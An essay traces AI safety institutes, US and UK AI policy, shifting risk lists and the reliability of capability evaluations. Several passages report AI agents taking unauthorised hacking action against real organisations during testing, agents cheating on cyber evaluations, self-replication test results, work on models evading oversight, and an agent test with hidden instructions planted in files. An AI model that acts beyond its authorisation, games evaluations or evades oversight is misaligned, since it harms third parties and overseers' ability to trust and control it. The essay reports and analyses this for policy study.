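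Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that the White House's cyber office held two meetings in one week, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Other officials were considering an order on vetting all new models before release, and briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so officials could not solve the problem by dealing with one company.

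One of Axios' sources said that the Pentagon plan was in progress before Mythos appeared, but the model's arrival made it urgent. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. The White House now had to draft guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models anyway. The model's arrival thus exposed a contradiction in how officials treated the same American firm, as both a security threat and a source of defences, which suggests that deciding who is an adversary can be as political as deciding what counts as bias.

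The administration had an obvious reason to present the new testing as security policy, because the danger was cyber-attack. The label probably also helped politically. Many of the ideas under discussion had appeared in the order that Trump revoked, and his officials could hardly revive them as safety policy after spending a year dismantling it. Economic and technology advisers also worried about anything that might complicate product releases, while national security staff worried about a major attack using AI. Describing the tests as a defence against hackers could satisfy the security staff and still allow the advisers to say that the government opposed regulation. Companies had their own reason to cooperate. People at the leading ones told Axios that a partnership might spare them "more draconian steps".

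Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), followed in June and has the same double message. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would hold back innovation, then sets out security measures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the order a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. The threatened parties are now hospitals, banks, utilities and the government's own networks. The order also changes who the experts are, giving the Treasury and two security agencies the task of designing the tests, although they may build on the US centre's work.

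### "Super intelligence", September 2026

That September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an order telling US agencies to use the winning name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no mention of any other consultation in the order.

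The order applies to federal letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It defines super intelligence the way American law already defines AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

As Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. In federal documents the term now covers every system that meets the old legal definition of AI, however modest, so a civil servant who wants to warn about superintelligence in the original sense needs another word.

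Agencies complied with the order quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the standards agency's old AI topic page with a new title. It was last changed the day after the order, but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that senior NASA officials pushed to speed up the changes and that some employees were concerned. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

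On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

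- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

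None of these layers is a government test, but the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three examples of demonstrable risks that the US centre gives. The companies therefore promised to watch for the dangers on the centre's list, but did not promise to go through the centre. They also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that such incidents occurred during testing. That danger fits poorly with a policy built around adversaries, because no criminal or foreign power is directing the model.

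Here the AI industry's freedom to continue seemed to need protection. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a Politico report that describes the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The companies became the experts. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

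At the US centre, which became CAISSI, mostly the wording changed. NIST's description repeats the six tasks from Lutnick's statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". New drafts also use "SI", so the centre's proposed guidance on uplift is about "SI-Driven Uplift".

### Whether shared science can survive

The main objection to putting security first is that scientists need to check one another's results. Secrecy and rivalry make this harder, and outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the classified thresholds in the June 2026 order may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

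Rivalry gives Chinese developers, and neutral governments choosing between suppliers, reason to distrust an American finding against a Chinese model, even when it is published. Openness can reduce this distrust. Other laboratories can run their own tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the centre assessed in 2026, because anyone can download it. They cannot test an unreleased American model that the centre examines in a classified setting.

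Allies have continued to cooperate. Kyle promised to share the British institute's research with them, and the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. This cooperation works well enough against a common enemy, but less well against dangers that every country faces, such as models that act against their developers' intentions, because it excludes Chinese laboratories that could also build such models.

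Supporters can reply that without the backing of people who care about security, there might be no institute left to share anything. This is plausible in the American case. The institute came close to serious cuts while the administration was removing most of its predecessor's safety policies. Because it survived, the government had a testing body and working agreements with companies when Mythos appeared, and could sign three more agreements within a month.

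It is less certain that the institute had to drop the word "safety" to survive. Days before Lutnick's announcement, officials still planned to keep it, and an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. The survival argument is weaker still for Britain, where Kyle presented the new name as a clearer description of work the government already intended to continue.

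## Whose list of risks prevailed, and what it left out

The name changes in 2025 and 2026 came with new reasons for testing AI models, but the tests still dealt mostly with hacking and weapons. The list of dangers behind these tests is older than either institute. It appeared in nearly its present form in July 2023, a month after Ian Hogarth took over the British taskforce.

### Four dangers in July 2023

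*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose first author was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives four examples of what a dangerous model might do. Such a model might let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. It might also produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyber-attacks on an unprecedented scale, or evade human control by deceiving people.

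Eight of the 24 authors listed affiliations with organisations that build AI models: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm. A ninth did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. The other authors' affiliations included universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six principal authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Companies therefore had a large part in the paper, but the affiliations don't show who proposed which danger, and the authors did not all endorse every claim.

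The list was a forecast, since the authors thought that the models then on the market did not yet have abilities this dangerous. Part of their evidence on chemical weapons was an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it found over 40,000 candidate molecules. But that system was a narrow model, which the paper's definition of frontier AI excludes. The forecast about hacking has since come true, as the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

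Anderljung and his co-authors did not present the four dangers as a complete list. They wanted frontier regulation to be one part of a broader set of policies, and also wanted governments to deal urgently with the risks of existing systems. Later documents often repeated the list without this qualification.

Broader lists of risks were available at the time. OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 covered weapons, hacking and disinformation, but also unfair treatment of social groups, privacy and effects on the economy. The commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 included testing for risks ranging from biological and chemical threats to bias and discrimination. That summer, a company could include discrimination in its safety testing without having to justify the choice.

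### The lists of autumn 2023

Britain also began with a broad agenda. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published days before the Bletchley summit, described the summit's subjects as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". *Frontier AI*, a longer discussion paper that officials wrote for the summit, had sections on bias, jobs and the quality of public information as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also listed concentrated market power as a factor that could worsen other risks.

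The experts who commented on the discussion paper had varied views. They included Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper; Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of catastrophe. The officials acknowledged that they had omitted many risks and that some experts thought other risks were overstated. They called a loss of public trust in AI the "overarching risk", because it would deny people the benefits of the technology. It is odd to rank this above biological weapons, and a loss of trust would threaten the AI industry as much as the public.

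*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. A more general sentence mentions bias and privacy among the subjects that need attention. The passage addressed to developers is narrower. It encourages them to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control", and adds only a phrase about amplifying "other risks". Societal harms had been one of the summit's three subjects, but they almost disappeared from what the governments asked of companies.

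The first company frameworks came out before and after the summit. Anthropic's, published in September 2023, focused on catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons and cyber-attacks as examples, and on models that might act on their own. OpenAI's followed in December with four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The July paper had listed the same four dangers in a different order.

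### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

The commitments that companies signed at Seoul in May 2024 let each company choose which dangers to cover. The governments' own statement from the summit was more specific. The AI Security Institute later pointed out that the negotiated text "specifically called out" help with chemical and biological weapons and models' ability to evade human oversight.

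The companies were free to choose which dangers to cover, and they mostly chose the same ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks, out of the twenty that had signed the commitments by then. When METR first compared the frameworks in August 2024, all of them set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR's examples are help with biological weapons, cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves and models that automate AI research.

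The industry's shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses an even shorter list. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* says the capabilities worth testing for are those that could increase threats from CBRN weapons, advanced cyber-attacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says catastrophic risks are "commonly" grouped into the same three, so by the end of 2025 a writer on the subject could treat the list as background knowledge.

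This short version of the list no longer included persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its tracked categories in April 2025 and chose to address it through its rules on how customers may use its products. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Companies that employ very similar experts can therefore disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list as a fourth danger.

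Two legal texts turned parts of the list into duties in 2025. One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other "systemic" risks. An appendix lists examples of areas to consider, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Each company judges whether its own model poses any of these other risks.

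Large-scale discrimination is the risk that was most clearly demoted in this history. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, had it on the main list. In the third draft, in March 2025, it was among the risks that companies could consider if they saw a reason to.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyber-attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A model that treated a million loan applicants unfairly would not qualify, however large the total loss, because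 the harm would not come from a single incident.

In the table below, "required" means a company covered by the document must assess the risk. "Optional" means the company must consider the subject but can decide its model poses no such risk. "Named" means the document lists the risk without requiring a company to test for it. For Seoul, the table uses the governments' list of severe risks. The terms of the American agreements of May 2026 are not public, so the last row uses the dangers the US centre gives as examples of its priorities.

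| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyber-attack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination | Labour | Environment | Surveillance or privacy | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic's framework, September 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
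| British discussion paper, October 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
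| UK AISI's research agenda, May 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US agreements, May 2026 | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

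Weapons are the only danger that appears in every row. Loss of control is missing only from the last row, an omission that fits Howard Lutnick's preference for risks that someone can already demonstrate. Discrimination appears in both British-led documents of 2023, but after that only in Europe, where it is optional. Labour appears once, although the Code's "economic security" comes close to it.

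The table shows which subjects the documents mention, so it gives little indication of how much work anyone did on them. It also makes documents with different legal force look alike. SB 53 is a statute, the Code binds only companies that sign it, and a research agenda binds nobody.

### What the order of appearance can show

The best evidence of direct influence is a match in wording. On 30 October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined the models whose developers would have to report to the government. One of its three examples of danger was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The corresponding item in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published less than four months earlier, is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Both texts also describe a non-expert who uses a model to "design"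 and "synthesize" weapons. The order's drafters had almost certainly read the paper, or something based on it, but they left personalised disinformation out of their definition.

Jade Leung, one of the paper's principal authors, left OpenAI for the British taskforce that October. The list could have reached the institute through her, but her move does not show that it did, since the taskforce had already written about cyber-attacks and biology in September.

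The order in which lists of risks appeared is, on its own, weak evidence that one influenced another. Governments worried about terrorists using pathogens long before they worried about chatbots, and the fear of losing control of AI comes from an older literature on human extinction. Two authors who drew on the same earlier work would produce similar lists even if neither had read the other.

Influence also ran from government to companies. Britain encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, which gave them a reason to write down categories that officials would recognise. In February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute's testing updates gave "insight" into which risks it was prioritising, and recommended that they consider these when developing products. If a company framework published after that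 date resembles the institute's list, either could have influenced the other.

Researchers and company staff had assembled the list by July 2023, and the institutes opened that November, so the institutes did not invent it. Anyone else who wanted the vocabulary could go to the same sources, so the institutes were not an obligatory passage point for it. A company that writes a framework for SB 53 takes its categories from that Californian statute. The institutes contributed later by turning the categories into tests that several governments could run. This made the categories more exact, but it also made the list harder to change, because a new category now needs new tests before anyone can compare results.

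The dates cannot explain why some officials dropped other dangers, such as discrimination or job losses. These officials may have thought the dangers less severe, too hard to measure, or already covered by other laws. All three reasons are plausible, but the documents rarely give one.

### What the counts show

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how three companies that make general-purpose chatbots write about safety in 75 public documents. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language creates authority and makes some arrangements seem natural. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable. The companies mostly wrote about governance as a matter for internal committees and called for regulation selectively.

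De and her colleagues also found that companies present risk as expansive and urgent, requiring constant monitoring and step-by-step product releases. Yet the same industry's safety frameworks list few risks, so a company can talk about risk very broadly while promising to act on only three or four kinds. The study's method depends on interpretation, however, and De and her colleagues began from a conception of safety that includes equity and inclusion, so a reader with a different conception might find less to object to in the same documents. They also did not compare companies with governments, so their results cannot show which borrowed the other's language.

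A shortage of research on the other harms probably does not explain the short list. Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers, which found the safety and ethics fields so separate, also found at least as much research on ethics as on safety. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check whether each match was really about the subject. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 were purely about safety and 609 mixed the two. Officials who wanted to test for unfair treatment could therefore have found plenty of researchers to ask.

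Papers that mix the two fields depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. An institute that recruits from one field is therefore unlikely to meet many people from the other through its new staff's co-authors. But three of the twelve conferences in the study specialise in ethics, safety or security, and the choice of conferences affects the balance between the fields. The study also does not measure which papers governments read.

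UK AISI's index of its posts listed 97 entries from February 2024 to late October 2026. At least seven report on how well models carry out cyber-attacks, and over a dozen deal with models that evade oversight or with ways to control them. Five are labelled "Human Influence" and one is about work. No title or summary mentions discrimination, pollution, energy use, surveillance, or concentration of power.

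This count of posts is a poor guide to how much effort the institute puts into each subject. Only two entries are labelled "Chem-Bio", although biology has been central to the institute's testing from the start. The institute keeps much of that work secret, so a subject can be rare in the index because it is sensitive. Secrecy probably doesn't explain why discrimination is missing from the index, since the institute published its career-advice experiment openly.

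*AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that developers report results on "responsible AI" benchmarks far less often than on capability benchmarks. The same index records 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from better reporting. These totals don't show which kinds of incident increased, so they support more measurement in general but not any particular list of risks.

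### British work outside the core list

Britain's institute, at least, has studied risks other than weapons, hacking and runaway models. In December 2025, its researchers and colleagues from several universities published one of the largest studies of AI persuasion so far in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

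In an earlier study, researchers estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice around the 2024 general election. In experiments with over 2,800 people, talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. Many people had expected a worse result, and an institute that looked only for alarming findings would have had little reason to publish such a reassuring one.

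UK AISI's index also lists work on chatbots that flatter their users, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, fraud, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* had a section on effects on society, which according to techUK covered emotional support from chatbots and the early use of AI agents in finance. The report describes these effects as "early signs", whereas its sections on dangerous capabilities have long series of test results. Success rates on its self-replication tests, for example, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

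This broadens the list more for some subjects than for others. Persuasion was one of the original four dangers, so by studying it the British institute kept an item that others had dropped. The work on flattery and emotional support goes further, because the harm comes from ordinary use, without an attacker or rogue model. The February 2026 study of work tested how much AI models raise productivity on common tasks. Its results may help predict effects on jobs, but it did not measure job losses.

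*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why adding subjects may not be enough. It criticises the British institute's "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, for starting from a possibly dangerous capability and working out how it could lead to harm. The essay recommends starting from the harm. One of its examples is reports of people whose mental health suffered after long conversations with chatbots. Chatbots' safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. This harm involves no dangerous skill, so someone who started with a list of dangerous skills would probably not have looked for it. The British institute's research on emotional support partly answers this criticism, but it came after many people had started using chatbots for this.

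### What moved elsewhere and what disappeared

A subject missing from an institute's list may have gone to another body. The EU AI Act, for example, has separate rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and it bans some forms of surveillance, such as building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. The label "optional" in the Code therefore understates how far European law addresses discrimination, surveillance and the environment. Rules about particular uses or documentation cover these subjects, and the Code deals with the remaining risks of the most advanced models.

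According to *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, the Trump administration left in place requirements for US federal agencies to test their AI systems and address a set of risks. The agencies do this testing themselves, however, and the rules do not apply to private companies.

Britain's arrangements are less complete. The government has a Future of Work Unit, which worked with the institute on the productivity study, and the Competition and Markets Authority has reviewed the market for foundation models. Peter Kyle told Parliament that discrimination had returned to the department's work on assurance and its grants for fairer systems. Neither gives anyone the institute's early access to frontier models. The institute's minister has told it to concentrate on other things, although it is the public body best able to find out before release whether a chatbot that millions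 of teenagers will use gives poorer ones worse career advice.

Some framings of risk were not taken up by any other agency. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The plan did not assign these subjects to a different agency, because the White House did not think they belonged in federal AI policy at all. Concentration of political power was dropped more quietly. British ministers mentioned it in the institute's founding paper in 2023, but the institute never created a test or a research team for it, and a competition authority can deal only with its commercial side.

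Members of Parliament now want to fill at least part of this gap. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommended a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies, alongside rules on dangerous models. A person could then complain about an AI system without first showing that a safety institute had listed the harm.

### Dangers inside the companies

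The largest recent change to the list concerns where the dangers arise. On 28 July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing for hacking skills took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports the institute's view that this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic point to "a shift in the risk landscape". Harm might come from capable agents in a research setting as well as from people who misuse a public product.

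The AI Security Institute developed this idea in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, carried in Sina Finance's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), gives more of the reasoning. Earlier safety tests mainly checked whether a model was safe to release, but a model with enough autonomy, particularly one good at hacking, can cause harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally.

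Including dangers that arise during development changes who might cause harm, but the feared outcomes are still mostly cyber-attacks and loss of control, and discrimination and jobs are still not on the list. In the earlier documents, the typical culprit was a criminal or terrorist with access to a released model, and the company was the institute's partner in stopping that person. If the danger arises during development, someone also has to inspect the company's own monitoring, security and working habits. A test just before release comes too late to address that danger, and it covers only the model.

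The idea has precedents in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which in 2023 called for governments to intervene at every stage from development onwards and suggested assessing risks before training starts. Anderljung is also a co-author of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three weeks before the institute's paper. It recommends giving independent evaluators access to a company's systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would have, and having them examine how the company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally. Some of the people who drew up the first list are therefore revising it, and they have found a danger that the companies had less reason to publicize. This counts against the simplest version of the charge that the list serves the industry.

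The AI Security Institute does not want to make any of this compulsory. It offers to help companies develop good practice, which might later inform formal standards. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought the government should go further, and included weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in the British system. A more basic gap, which it listed first, is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to decide this and answer to Parliament for it. Three years of lists had settled which dangers to measure, but a tester who finds that a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten still has no official threshold to compare that result with.

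## Whether the tests can bear the authority placed on them

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A minister who wants to act on that result also has to accept that the model is good at breaking into networks generally, although the score covers only one, and that this skill puts real companies at risk.

### From a score to a capability

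Chance is one source of error in these tests. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, at 95% confidence. A newer version of the model succeeded six times in ten, which is consistent with 31% to 83%, so these counts alone cannot show that the newer version was better. The first takeover still proved that a model could do it.

A score can also be too low because of how the testers ran the model. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent may use on a task. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit changes the measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move, so a graph of AI progress partly reflects the limits evaluators set.

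Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the answer by a route the designers did not intend gets credit for a skill it may not have, although finding such routes is itself a useful skill for a hacker.

Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. NIST gives the example of people citing accuracy on a benchmark of mathematics problems as evidence of mathematical reasoning. It also warns that people generalise some results without justification.

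Lastly, a test can become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network the British institute had built. The institute now knows that both models have at least a minimum level of hacking skill, but it can't use this test to measure how much better the next model is.

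### From a capability to a danger

The British institute's simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended bank. The danger also depends on who can get the model, whether its safeguards work, and what an attacker could have done without it.

Uplift studies are meant to settle the last of these points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts only what a model adds beyond conventional tools as harmful uplift, so a study needs a control group of similar people who attempt the same task without the model.

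In biology, for example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out, giving 153 novices tasks that together modelled recovering a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, while the control group had only the internet.

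| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Difference, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1 point (−9 to +6) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +14 points (−2 to +29) |

On the main outcome, the group with AI did very slightly worse. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI access cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

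The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished the workflow that the trial had little power to detect a difference in its main outcome. It therefore can't exclude a modest rise in novices' success rate, which might matter a great deal if one success could start an epidemic.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard social science framework for judging such trials. The framework separates four questions: whether chance explains a difference, whether the AI caused it, whether the task captures the intended skill, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. The paper adds a principle about letting others check and repeat the work. Active Site's trial does well on cause because it assigned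 people at random. It is weaker on chance, and weakest on whether the result still holds.

That last weakness became clearer in November 2026, when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice. In one illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Many people had attributed the disappointing result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can learn from text. If bad advice was also to blame, newer models could produce a different result. But better advice shows only that the models are more capable, and researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out whether novices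 can use it.

Repeating this trial is hard because, as METR points out, in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A company can give a new model a biology exam in an afternoon, but the trial took a summer, and its results appeared the following February. The control group also gets harder to define each year as search engines put AI-written answers above their results.

On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the US centre's draft guidance on methods for measuring uplift. The guidance comes late, since companies have had thresholds for help with biological weapons since 2023 and chose them before anyone had agreed how to tell whether a model had crossed them. An agreed method would help most if it made reporting the control group and confidence interval alongside the headline result normal practice, because "no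 significant uplift" can mean either that a model adds little or that the trial was too small to detect an effect.

### The same test in nine languages

The institutes' international network has examined its own methods in public. In its joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, say the purpose was more to learn about testing agents than to judge the models.

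For the fraud and leakage tests, members translated 156 English tasks into eight other languages, from French to Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but either a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the task was vague enough that the agent might send private information to the wrong person. Two unnamed models attempted the tasks with simulated tools. Human annotators and two further models marked each attempt as safe or unsafe, so that the network could compare the verdicts.

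The larger model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English did slightly better than the other languages when the two models' results were combined, but the difference came only from the larger model. Differences between languages were not consistent across the types of task. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, and the network ran each combination of model and language only once.

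The definition of a pass causes more trouble than the sampling error. On vague but harmless tasks, the annotators failed both agents that leaked data and agents that could not use the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so part of the apparent danger was a lack of skill. The opposite error also occurred when some agents treated a hidden malicious instruction as ordinary text and copied it without acting on it. This looks like resistance to an attack but may only mean that the attack was badly written.

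Translation also introduced faults. If a name was changed in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool failed. A simulated search of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, did not accept the commands that the real site does. Agents sometimes noted that they were in a simulation, and one made up identity data while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relied on automated judges would know least about safety in those languages, where it may also have the fewest staff to check.

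Prompts affected the judging too. The network's original instructions to the judges listed only ways to fail, and it had to rewrite them. France then tried a simpler version, because the judges were being asked to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. By contrast, South Korea saw no significant difference in safety when it varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

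These problems are ordinary for a young method, and the network deserves credit for publishing them. But they are a reason to doubt that the tests can provide the common scale some supporters hope for. Two governments could run the same tasks on the same model and report different pass rates because one translated the tools more carefully.

### "Four to seven months"

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. The range comes from two kinds of test, but when it is quoted outside the institute, it sounds like one estimate with a margin of error.

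The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may stall there from difficulty sustaining a long task as well as from a lack of hacking skill.

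The other open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, fits the headline less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network the gap was more than seven months, because V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

UK AISI adds that it made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It also says the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open model that took four months to match February's best model will not necessarily match April's best by August.

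An official at the institute gave a similar figure in June, before the analysis came out, saying open models might be only five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the published range as a finding about the most capable open models. The Decoder's article gave the full range, but its headline gave only the four months. The AI Security Institute had also reported a gap of "between four and eight months" in December 2025, but that figure came from outside data on general performance. A reader who compared the two figures might conclude that little had changed, although the institute's own cyber tests showed the gap narrowing.

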